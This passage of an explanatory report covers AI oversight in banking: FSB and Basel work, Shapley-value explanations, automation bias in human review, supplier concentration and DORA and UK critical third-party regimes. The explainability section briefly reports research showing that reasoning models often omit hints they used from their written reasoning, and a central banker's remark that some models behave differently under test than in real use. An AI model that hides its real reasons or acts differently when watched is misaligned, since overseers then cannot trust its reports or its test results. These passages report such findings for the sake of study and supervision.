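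The practices were nevertheless a poor fit for this problem. The FSB did not develop them to address the risks of frontier models, although some would help firms respond, as Orrick (2026) noted. They mainly concern AI that a firm has chosen to use, while the immediate danger of frontier models comes from attackers who use them. The FSB's draft mentioned models that can find security flaws and write working attacks by themselves. A bank that bans AI from its own offices is as exposed to such attacks as any other. The practice on cyber security would help it somewhat. Under that practice, firms include AI scenarios in their tests and exercises, share information and, where appropriate, use AI tools for defence.

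On 31 August 2026 the FSB (2026) published a letter to the G20 in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, raised AI's effect on cyber risk. He also warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction. A serious cyberattack on a bank or payment system would do more damage if markets were already falling.

The FSB (2026) published Bailey's next letter on 12 October, before a G20 meeting in Bangkok. The letter introduced the finished practices, one of the reports that came with it at the request of the United States, which held the G20 presidency. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reported that another was a consultation on making regulation and supervision more efficient and more focused on risk, and that the safe adoption of AI will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027. The FSB also intends to update the practices as the technology changes.

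### The Basel Committee's narrower path

Since 2024, the Basel Committee has addressed AI mainly in terms of security and losses. It discussed cyber attacks in May 2026 and plans to review its loss categories. In its June draft, the FSB cited its own 2025 report and two publications by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the body for securities regulators, as guidance specific to AI. It cited the Basel Committee's 2024 report only as a source on the benefits of AI.

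The work of the FSB and the Basel Committee could still complement each other. The FSB has published its advice without evidence that firms that follow it have fewer failures. If banks recorded AI losses consistently, supervisors could eventually compare losses at banks that set approval triggers for their AI agents with losses at banks that did not. If the Basel Committee ever turned part of the FSB's advice into a standard, its members would be expected to write it into their national rules.

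## Explaining a model's output, and keeping a human in the decision

Supervisors mention explainability and human review more often than any other safeguard when a bank can't validate a model in the usual way. Both have serious weaknesses, and by 2026 some officials openly doubted human review.

### Four people who want to know why

A random forest estimates that a loan applicant has a 14 per cent chance of default, and the bank refuses her because its limit is 10 per cent. The validator, the loan officer, the applicant and the supervisor may all want to know why. The Basel Committee had already accepted that the right type of explanation may vary with the user.

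*Managing explanations*, a 2025 Financial Stability Institute paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, distinguishes between global explainability, which concerns a model's general behaviour and matters most to validators, and local explainability, which concerns the inputs that drove a particular output. A loan officer needs a local explanation within a minute or so. If missed payments drove the score, and the file contains a letter from another lender admitting it recorded a payment wrongly, the officer can overrule the model.

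A counterfactual explanation gives the customer the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved a mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15 per cent lower. This is easy to understand but gives a validator almost no information about the model. Several such changes may exist, and the customer may be unable to make some of them, such as spending ten more years in the same job. If a bank quotes exact thresholds, some applicants will also learn to meet them by moving a debt elsewhere for a month.

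A supervisor mainly wants evidence that the bank understands and controls its model, so it might compare the reasons the bank gave customers it refused with what the model did. Merkeviciute, an official at the European Banking Authority, wants bankers always to be able to explain to customers and regulators how they use AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

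Official definitions of explainability differ partly because they are meant for different people. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which suits a validator. The OECD wants the people whom an AI system affects to understand how it reached an outcome. A bank can meet the first definition with a technical report that would be useless under the second. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so even a decision tree soon becomes too large to take in.

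### Shapley values, worked through

In the European survey that Crisanto and colleagues cite, banks used Shapley values more than any other explanation technique. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among members who had contributed different amounts. In a credit model, it divides the gap between one applicant's estimate and the average among the model's variables.

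Suppose the forest uses only income and missed payments. With no information about the applicant, the predicted default rate is the average, 4 per cent. With income only it is 6 per cent, with missed payments only 9 per cent, and with both 14 per cent. There are therefore 10 points to divide. The difficulty is that the number of points a variable adds depends on whether it comes first or second, so Shapley's method averages over both orders:

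| Order | Points from income | Points from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 6 − 4 = 2 | 14 − 6 = 8 |
| Missed payments first | 14 − 9 = 5 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Income accounts for 3.5 of the 10 points and missed payments for 6.5. On their own, they add only 2 and 5 points. The other 3 points appear only when the model has both facts, and the method gives each variable half of them. An officer who sees 3.5 and 6.5 can't tell that some of the points come from the combination. A validator would want to know, because a forest that treats low income and missed payments together as much worse than either alone could raise its estimates sharply in a recession, when many borrowers have both problems.

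With n variables, the share of variable i is

φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other variables, |S| is the number of variables in the set, and v(S) is the prediction from that set alone. With two variables, each term has a weight of one half, as in the table. Twenty variables have about a million sets, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work for decision trees. The best-known tool is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations.

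A forest normally needs a value for every input. To get the figure for "missed payments only", the software keeps this applicant's missed payments, fills in incomes from a reference group of other people, runs the forest once for each income and averages the results.

### What the 6.5 points do not show

Subtracting the 6.5 points from her estimate does not give the estimate she would have had with a clean payment record. If few people in the reference group had missed a payment, that estimate would probably have been near 6 per cent, the income-only figure, rather than 7.5 per cent. The points also do not show that missed payments cause default. She may have missed them because she lost her job. In that case, a friend paying on time for her would have improved her score without making the loan safer.

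The split also depends on the reference group. If the bank compares her with people who have mostly missed payments too, the figures might be 8 per cent with no information, 12 per cent with income only, 9 per cent with missed payments only, and still 14 per cent with both. Income now accounts for 4.5 points and missed payments for 1.5. The forest, the applicant and the estimate are the same, but the main reason for the refusal is now her income. Both splits are valid because each compares her with different people, but a customer who receives only the reasons won't know which comparison the bank made.

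Filling in values can also create people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job. The forest's training data included no one like that, so its estimates for them mean little, but those estimates still count in the average. Jaywing, a consultancy, warns that a bank could use SHAP to defend a refusal and later learn that the explanation was unstable because the method's assumptions did not hold.

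Shapley values also divide up an estimate whether or not it is right. If people like this applicant actually default 7 per cent of the time, the bank should have lent to her, but it could not tell that from the 3.5 and 6.5.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also cite research showing that opaque models can be manipulated to produce misleading explanations. These problems matter most in a dispute, because the lender chooses the explanation method and the reference group, and the customer sees only the result.

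For these reasons, Shapley values require care, but they still help a validator notice when a variable with no obvious link to credit has a large share, and they help an officer decide which part of the file to check first.

### Why the method does not carry over to language models

Shapley values suit a model that has a fixed list of inputs and returns one number, so they are a poor fit for a language model that summarises a loan file. The language model's inputs are words and parts of words, perhaps 3,000 for a short file, and the number of possible subsets has 904 digits. Removing a word can also reverse the meaning, as when "has not missed a payment" becomes "has missed a payment". The output is a paragraph, so there is no single number to divide among the inputs. Analysing the file also can't show what the model learned in training.

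One alternative is to trace sources, for example with the vetted libraries that some banks already use. But a passage that supports a sentence is not necessarily the reason the model wrote it. Some researchers look inside the model instead. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used "attribution graphs" to partially trace the steps from a prompt to an answer in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph is a research result about one prompt, and it would not help an officer with 100 files to read that day.

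Another option is to test outputs. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium is a forum that the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). One of its working groups defined the explainability of generative AI by outcomes, including whether a system behaves as intended, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June. The group's members suggested adversarial testing, human review and records of decisions as ways to demonstrate explainability. This is practical, but it stretches the meaning of "explainability". A test can show that a summary leaves out irregular income without showing why, and a pass rate doesn't answer a customer who asks for a reason. Tests can also mislead, because some models behave differently in tests from how they behave in real use, as Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, pointed out in *Agents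 of change* (2026).

The easiest way to explain a model's output is to ask the model for its reasons. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that one member at the February meeting thought tracking a language model's reasoning could help people assess how its decisions evolve. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes their reasoning look easy to track, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that an appealing explanation may not represent how the model reached its conclusion.

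Experiments support them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The questions were not about loans, but a bank has no obvious reason to expect a fuller account of why a model described an applicant as risky.

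If an officer suspects that the assistant reacts to applicants' addresses, the bank can test this without relying on the assistant's own explanations. It changes only the address in a file and runs each version 100 times. If the assistant calls the applicant risky 30 times with one address and 50 times with the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. The address matters, even if every written explanation mentions only debt. However, somebody has to suspect the address before the bank can run this test.

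### Trading explainability against performance

*Managing explanations*, by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, examines model risk documents from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple of the documents mention explainability by name, but much of what they require depends on it. For example, boards must be able to challenge a model, and validators must be able to judge whether it is conceptually sound.

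The rules are also stricter for models with higher risk ratings, and complexity raises the rating. So banks must give the most thorough explanations for the models they are least able to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. For bought models, the US and Japanese authorities let banks adjust their validation when the supplier withholds details. But the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a bank must not treat a bought model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. In a 2024 British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood their AI because it came from outside, so many would probably not meet the Emirati requirement.

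Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say authorities could, in principle, require inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least good explainers for opaque ones. *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, recommends that policy distinguish models that people can understand by design from explanations added afterwards, especially in high-risk uses. The example of the shifting reference group supports that view.

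Pérez-Cruz and colleagues then suggest how authorities could recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance:

1. The bank sets a standard of explainability for each use, which is higher where a decision needs explaining to customers or regulators, or where an error would be costly.
2. The developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing the two in a range of scenarios with very different inputs.
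3. If the complex model falls somewhat short of the standard but performs "unambiguously and significantly better", the authority could allow it, depending on the risk of the use.
4. The bank accepts safeguards in return, such as frequent stability tests, some by outsiders, and closer monitoring and human oversight. A circuit breaker would halt the model in extreme conditions, and in the most sensitive uses the bank would have to be ready to stop using it quickly.

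They are more cautious about models that help to set a bank's capital. One option is to allow opaque models only for certain kinds of loan, and the other is a higher output floor. The output floor in Basel III, the international capital rules, stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives £10 billion and the bank's models give £6 billion, the bank has to use £7.25 billion, and at the 8 per cent minimum it holds £580 million of capital instead of £480 million. With a floor of 85 per cent, it would hold £680 million, so an opaque model could still help the bank choose borrowers but would save less capital.

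The proposal sensibly recognizes the harm a ban would do. The simple loan formula that credited people for forty years in one job was fully explainable and still wrong, and a bank that avoids a better model because it can't explain it will refuse some customers who would have repaid and lend to some who won't. The weak point is the third step, because a model that performs unambiguously better over ten calm years may be better only in calm conditions. Stress scenarios help only partly, because people have to invent them.

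Banks may also gain less accuracy than they assume by giving up explainability. Canada's supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto research body, have argued that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, has questioned firms' tendency to default to complex models, according to Jaywing. The proposal by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would still require supervisors who can judge a bank's comparison, and they admit that training such supervisors is not trivial.

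### Human review at scale

Human oversight is one of the safeguards in step 4, so the proposal relies partly on reviewers being able to notice errors. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment, makes it doubtful that they can. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 to 46 per cent.

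The experiment tested only 27 radiologists, and its results may not apply to loan officers. But loan officers may have the harder task, because they have to predict whether a borrower will repay, while a radiologist can see the tumour. More experienced radiologists did better in the experiment, which is awkward for banks that hope AI will let them employ fewer experienced staff.

Even a fairly alert reviewer can add more mistakes than they remove if the model is accurate enough. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 lending recommendations a day and gets 3 per cent, or 30, wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, which leaves 12, but also overrules 2 per cent of the 970 sound recommendations, which adds about 19. The bank ends the day with 31 mistakes instead of 30, and has also paid for the review. If the model got 10 per cent wrong, the same reviewer would cut 100 mistakes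 to 58.

In general, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of sound recommendations the reviewer overturns. With c at 60 per cent and f at 2 per cent, review stops helping once the model's error rate falls below about 3.2 per cent. The count treats all mistakes as equal, which they aren't. A reviewer who prevents one large bad loan at the price of several small wrongful refusals may still save the bank money, though the refused customers would see it differently.

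Banks have similar doubts from practice. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three round tables held with regulated firms in late 2025. Participants said that understanding how inputs map to outputs was no longer a tenable basis for validating complex models, and that AI agents also challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. Firms have an interest in this conclusion because reviewers are expensive. But they also have a lot to review, since 55 per cent of AI uses in the 2024 British survey involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024).

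### Officials who prefer accountability

In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop, according to Alexander. Another version of the article names IOSCO instead of the FSB. Regulators considered human checks on each output of generative AI an inadequate way to manage its risks. Alexander reported that they wanted firms to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before using the technology.

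On 30 June, Breeden told a European Central Bank forum in Sintra that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". She said that the existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. For trading, she raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A kill switch lets people stop a system without requiring them to approve each action.

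An executive who is accountable for the whole lending process has reason to pay for testing, set limits and withdraw a bad model, while a junior analyst who clicks "approve" 200 times a day can do none of this and may still get the blame. But the law may not say clearly enough what the executive has to answer for. Britain already holds named senior managers responsible for parts of a bank, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks this regime "does not provide a full answer" when AI replaces human decisions. A bank can also lend badly even when the executive can show that every committee met and every test was passed.

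### In defence of the reviewer

Most of the criticism concerns a person who checks every output, under time pressure, with the same information as the model, but a bank can use reviewers differently. The reviewer in the calculation catches more errors if they have information the model lacks, for example from a phone call to the applicant showing that an irregular income comes from a long-standing contract. Such a call takes perhaps twenty minutes, so the bank has to choose which cases to review, such as large loans, refusals close to the limit, and files where two models give different results.

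Banks can also measure how well reviewers catch errors. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch, and a bank could similarly plant files with known errors. If reviewers catch only 20 per cent of them, the bank learns that its safeguard is mostly ineffective, preferably before a recession. The bank could also have officers record their own view before they see the model's output, which should weaken automation bias but would use up much of the time that the model saves.

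Accountability also depends on review more than the officials' remarks suggest, because the executive who answers for the process can only act on faults that someone has found. If staff examine 50 randomly chosen files a day in depth for 20 working days and find 30 errors in those 1,000 files, the true error rate is probably between 2 and 4 per cent. This does little for individual applicants, since staff never see most files, but it gives the executive an error rate to act on. Automated monitoring could supply a similar figure for faults that somebody has already thought to look for, while people find the others by reading files.

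Finally, a customer who thinks the decision is wrong needs someone who can review the case and change the decision. European data protection law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions. Appeals also suit human review, because the customer has pointed out where the error may be and the officer has a reason to doubt the model. The applicant with the wrongly recorded missed payment could win her appeal in a few minutes, provided the bank told her that missed payments were the reason for its decision.

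## Outside suppliers of AI: contracts, concentration and direct oversight

A bank that buys an AI model from another company cannot inspect the model's inner workings, yet must answer for a service that the supplier designs, runs and changes. A separate problem arises when many banks buy from the same supplier, because one failure then affects all of them. A strict contract gives a bank more control over its supplier but does not reduce this shared dependence, and could increase it if the supplier with the best terms wins most of the market.

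### Where the bank's audit rights end

Suppose a bank pays a developer for a language model that summarises loan files. The bank has a contract only with the developer, which rents servers from a cloud company. The cloud company bought the chips in those servers from a chip maker. The FSB described this supply chain in 2024 and thought it was most concentrated among chip makers.

Under the Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), the bank's rights depend on whether the summaries are a critical service, meaning that losing them would seriously harm the bank.

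| Company | What it supplies | The bank's audit rights |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The summaries | The bank should consider, in any contract, rights to enter the premises, audit the company and obtain information |
| Cloud company | The servers that run the model | Only for a critical service, and only through the contract with the developer |
| Chip maker | The processors in the servers | None in practice |

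The Basel Committee calls the cloud company an "nth party", meaning a firm in the supplier's own supply chain. If the summaries are critical and the cloud company is essential to delivering them, the cloud company should take on the same obligations that the developer has to the bank, and the bank should have a right to audit both. The chip maker is harder to fit into this category because it sold goods to the cloud company, and the chips already installed would keep working if it closed. A long chip shortage could make the model slower or more expensive, but an audit by the bank would reveal little about that risk.

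Auditing the cloud company also does little to assess the quality of the summaries. An auditor can check the generators, the locks and the list of staff with access to the servers, but a bad summary is more likely to come from the developer's training data, some of which other firms may have supplied. Those firms finished their work before the bank signed its contract, so they are probably not essential to delivering the service, and the audit rights do not cover them.

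Few banks will send their own auditors to either company. If twenty banks each spend 15 days a year auditing the same developer, it faces 300 days of audits and will probably try to limit them. One joint audit of 60 days would be more thorough than any of the twenty and require three days' work from each bank. The Committee accepts joint audits and industry certificates, but it wants banks to use more than one form of assurance for critical services.

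### The Basel principles and a model that changes

The Basel Committee consulted on these principles in July 2024 and published them in December 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025). They are guidance for large international banks and their supervisors. For banks, they replace a 2005 paper on outsourcing, which means paying another firm to do work the bank would otherwise do itself. The new principles cover every service that a bank buys. This wider scope suits AI because few banks have ever had their own language model.

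The Committee wrote nine of the twelve principles for banks and the other three for supervisors. The principles cover a supplier arrangement from the first risk assessment to its termination, and apply to any technology, including payroll software and AI. The summarising model differs from payroll software because its developer can change it at any time, and the bank may not be able to tell what has changed.

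Before signing a contract, the bank does due diligence on the developer's skills, staff, internal controls, finances and legal disputes, and looks for alternatives. It should also weigh the risk of not buying, such as having to keep an obsolete system. Most of these checks work as well for an AI developer as for any other company. The bank should also test the model itself, though it can't rely on those results after the developer's next update.

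The contract is therefore the most important step. For critical services, the Basel Committee wants banks to have a right to "timely" information about material changes to the service. It mentions advance notice as an example of a condition on the supplier's own key suppliers. So a bank that copied its contract terms from the principles might be warned before its developer moved to another cloud company, but hear about a new version of the model on the day it arrived.

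The word "material" also causes trouble, because the developer will usually judge whether a change is material. In an invented example, the old model makes errors in 30 of 1,000 summaries, including 2 of the 50 that concern self-employed applicants. The new version makes 25 errors, but 5 of them concern self-employed applicants. The developer sees fewer errors overall and announces an improvement, although the error rate for self-employed applicants has risen from 4 to 10 per cent.

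A bank with enough bargaining power can ask for more than the principles suggest: a fixed version of the model for an agreed period, several weeks' access to the next version before the switch, and the right to keep the old version if the new one fails the bank's tests. Some developers already sell dated versions of their models with a retirement date. The bank still has to change versions eventually, but it knows when to test again.

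Monitoring covers the developer's performance, its controls and any change in its risks. The bank should review every arrangement regularly, and again when the supplier introduces new technology. It should keep a register of its suppliers and the key firms they rely on. The usual performance measures, such as availability, are a poor guide to how well a language model works. A supplier can keep a promise of 99.9 per cent availability, which allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, while its model's summaries get steadily worse.

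To notice that an unannounced update has made a model less accurate, the bank has to rerun a large set of its own test files. Suppose the error rate doubles from 3 to 6 per cent. If the bank accepts a false alarm about one time in thirty, a test of 100 files will detect the change only about 40 per cent of the time, while a test of 400 files will detect it nearly 90 per cent of the time. At 15 minutes a file, marking 400 summaries takes 100 hours.

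The last step is to plan for leaving the supplier. The Basel Committee distinguishes exit plans for planned terminations from exit strategies for unexpected ones. For critical services, both should cover how to move data, applications and models. The bank can keep its instructions to the model, its test files and the old summaries, but the developer is unlikely to hand over the model itself. Any replacement will need new instructions and another 100 hours of marking before officers can rely on it.

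The bank could keep a second model tested and ready. If each developer issues four updates a year, the bank would have to run eight rounds of tests, which would take 800 hours, or about half of one person's working year. A large bank may be able to spare that time. A small one will probably plan to go back to having staff read the files. The principles permit this, but it works only if the bank still employs enough people who can do it.

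### How authorities can find a shared supplier

Following these principles does not show a bank how many of its competitors use the same developer. The Basel Committee makes each bank responsible for its own concentration, and asks it to consider a supplier's importance to the whole system as far as reliable information allows. Supervisors are responsible for looking across banks, and the committee wants them to do so using banks' supplier registers, dependency maps and incident reports.

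The method comes largely from the Financial Stability Board's *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management and Oversight* (2023), a toolkit that the FSB published a year before its AI report. It contains tools for financial firms and others for authorities. The FSB was looking for a "systemic third-party dependency", which exists when an authority has identified that the failure of a service could affect financial stability. An authority could proceed as follows:

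1. It combines firms' registers into a list of critical services and the companies that provide them. Where there are no registers, it can use other sources, such as the plans that large banks keep for their own collapse.
2. It counts how many firms use each provider, how important those firms are, how many services they buy from it, and whether several services depend on the same infrastructure.
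3. It judges what would happen if the provider failed, including how quickly it could recover and how easily firms could switch.
4. It checks whether another regulator already covers the provider, as is often the case for energy and telecommunications companies.

The authority should repeat this from time to time, because a service can become easier or harder to replace.

For AI, the first step is the weak point. Suppose six of twenty banks buy a model directly from its developer, and nine more use loan software that contains the same model. If the banks' registers list only the companies they pay, the authority will count six banks that use the developer's model, when fifteen do. The toolkit allows for indirect dependence, but a bank can only report the firms it knows about, and a software vendor may not tell the bank whose model it uses.

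The FSB also suggested that banks, suppliers and authorities rehearse a failure together. These exercises could expose a flaw in the banks' exit plans that neither a bank nor a supervisor examining that bank alone would notice. If all fifteen banks name the same replacement developer, it may not have enough capacity to take them all in one morning.

In 2023, some jurisdictions had legal powers over suppliers or were acquiring them, while others could act only through banks. The FSB wrote the toolkit for both and expressed no preference. Many respondents to the consultation opposed its idea that suppliers might report incidents directly to financial authorities, according to the summary of comments (Financial Stability Board, 2023). In the final text, authorities could encourage suppliers to share such information.

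### The figures on concentration

The clearest figures on AI come from the 2024 British survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. The three most common cloud providers made up 73 per cent of all the cloud providers that firms named. The equivalent share was 44 per cent for model providers and 33 per cent for data providers. The lower share for models than for cloud fits the FSB's 2024 view that model development was the more competitive part of the market. The survey counts how often firms named a provider, so it does not show what would stop if that provider failed.

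Firms depended on the cloud long before generative AI. The British Treasury reported in a 2022 policy statement that over 65 per cent of UK firms had used the same four cloud infrastructure providers in 2020. The treasurers' reference page *Systemic third-party dependency* quotes the passage.

Use of AI has grown since then. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks now use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). That figure does not show how many developers supply those banks.

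Third parties caused a third of technology failures across the EU, according to the first annual incident figures, reported in Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). In France, 60 per cent of serious incidents had a direct or indirect link to an outside provider, according to Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France, cited in První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií* (2026). The French figure is probably higher partly because it includes incidents that a supplier was linked to but did not cause. Both figures cover technology in general, so they are more informative about cloud services and software than about AI models.

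### A power failure in London

Google's cloud in London failed at 7.08 a.m. local time on 20 October 2026. Online services at some British banks stopped working properly, according to Associated Press' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026).

A power supply fault took out one zone of Google's London region. Cloud companies divide each region into zones, which should fail separately. The fault affected databases, data analysis tools and a service that runs customers' applications, among other services. InternetUA's *Збій Google Cloud у Європі порушив роботу банківських застосунків і сервісів* (2026) reported that Google had corrected the fault and begun to restore its systems, but that the zone was still unavailable when the company issued an update later that day, and customers elsewhere in the region could expect errors and network trouble.

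A bank's own computers can be working normally during such a failure, but if its app cannot get a customer's balance from a database in London, the customer may think the bank is down. Customers in other countries can be affected too, because an app can depend on servers abroad. In Switzerland the fault mainly affected bank customers, according to Inside IT's *Grossausfall bei Google Cloud* (2026).

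The number of banks affected is uncertain. Complaints about Revolut and Lloyds Bank rose sharply on a website that tracks outages. InternetUA pointed out that such complaints do not prove that Google was the cause, and customers who cannot log in have no way of knowing whose server has failed.

Google advised its customers to move their work to another zone or region if they could. That advice helps only a bank that has prepared for it. Marijus Briedis, chief technology officer of the internet privacy company NordVPN, likewise said that a backup copy of the data is not enough without another system ready to take over and use it.

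This was a failure of cloud services, and the reports do not mention AI models. But a language model running in the same zone would also have stopped, and might have been harder to move than a database. The other region would need spare specialised chips, which are scarcer than ordinary servers. It would also need the same version of the model, or the bank would be using one it had never tested.

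### The case for large suppliers

Concentration among suppliers does not mean that banks should go back to running everything themselves. The Financial Stability Board wrote in its toolkit that concentration does not automatically create systemic risk and can sometimes make financial firms more resilient, including against cyber attacks. A large cloud company can afford several data centres and a big security team, while a small savings bank may have one server room and two people who know how to run it.

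In an invented example, each of twenty banks would have 10 hours of failure a year on its own servers but only 2 on a shared cloud. Moving to the cloud cuts the total from 200 bank-hours of failure to 40, so every bank has made a good decision. But when the banks ran their own servers, a customer whose bank was down could usually pay with a card from another. During the 2 hours of cloud failure, neither card works because all the banks are down at once.

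Whether that trade is worth making depends on how long the failure lasts. Losing card payments for two hours would be a nuisance, but losing them for two days could stop wages and rent payments and make people doubt the banks. The average does not show how long individual failures last, and a supplier with an excellent record may have had no long failures from which to estimate how often they happen.

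The argument is also stronger for servers than for AI models. A large cloud company can pay for spare generators, engineers and buildings that protect all its customers, and a bank can protect itself against the loss of a data centre by paying for space in another. A bank can't protect itself against an AI model's mistakes in the same way, because a second copy of the model would make the same ones.

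### Supervisors who oversee the suppliers

The EU and Britain have decided that supervisors need direct powers over the most important suppliers, in addition to those they have over banks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It sets common rules for financial firms on technology risk, incident reporting, resilience testing and contracts with technology suppliers. It also allows the three European supervisory authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) to designate suppliers as critical and oversee them.

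The authorities chose the first critical providers in three stages, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They first collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. With national supervisors, they then assessed each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in firms' critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace it. Finally, they notified the companies they had found critical and considered their objections. This method is close to the FSB's but also gives providers a legal right to be heard.

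In November 2025 they designated 19 companies. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) is alphabetical, and the grouping below is approximate because several of the companies do more than one kind of business.

| Main business | Companies designated in the EU |
|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Telecommunications and data centres | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange |
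| Technology services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

The list includes neither a specialist AI developer nor a chip maker. Google develops its own AI models, but its cloud business is on the list because of the services it provides to financial firms.

One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each company and can demand information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations. The law also allows fines in some circumstances. If a company does not follow a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using the service. This would be hard to do with a large cloud company, because it would cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent.

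There is also some doubt about how far the powers reach outside Europe. The authorities designated European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but for IBM and Bloomberg they designated the American company. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over the cloud providers could still be limited. An overseer can inspect a subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg, but the engineers who decide how the cloud works may be in Seattle.

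Britain gave its regulators similar powers by amending the Financial Services and Markets Act in 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", generally on the recommendation of the regulators. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee those suppliers jointly. Their rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no supplier for the first eighteen months. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came into force on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*.

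All four groups are also on the EU list. Britain requires them to manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, particularly in a major incident. Many companies had opposed this kind of direct contact with authorities when the FSB consulted on its toolkit. In January 2026 the European and British authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on oversight.

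Google Cloud had been under British oversight for 14 weeks when one of its London zones lost power. That is too short a time to judge the regime, and no regulator can rule out power failures. A better test will be whether the regulators find out why a fault in one zone caused problems elsewhere in the region and get Google to correct it.

In both systems banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. A bank must still carry out due diligence on a cloud company that the Treasury has designated, and the FCA stressed that designation is different from authorisation. Even so, customers and smaller banks may mistake designation for a mark of quality.

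### AI developers and the critical lists

Officials at a conference on DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining. There is no timetable, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the European or the British list.

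An AI supplier might want direct oversight because banks find it easier to buy from a company that a public authority has examined, and because answering one overseer's questions may be less work than answering those of several hundred banks. Oversight would also let the authorities demand documents that a developer refuses to show to any single customer.

High adoption makes only a partial case for designating a developer now, because the criteria also cover how much firms depend on a service. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in the autumn that most current uses of AI in finance involve limited autonomy, The Brussels Times reported. If a model that drafts emails fails, staff can write the emails themselves. The case becomes stronger as banks use models for fraud checks and lending. The first European designations came ten months after the law began to apply,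 so the authorities would do well to start collecting evidence before these uses spread.

If a bank uses a developer's model through Microsoft or Amazon, a designated company already provides the service, and an overseer can ask how that company would keep it running. But this oversight does not cover the developer. An overseer could find the servers in good order and still have no authority to ask the developer why a new version of the model behaved differently from the old one.

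Designation would also not address much of what worries validators. The British regime covers only the resilience of the services, and European oversight aims at sound management of technology risk. An overseer could reasonably ask how a developer tests each new version, how it would restore an old one and how much warning it gives banks. But a model that leaves irregular income out of its summaries is available, secure and running as its developer intended, so a supervisor concerned with resilience would have little reason to object, and the banks using it would still have to find the fault themselves.

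## The United States

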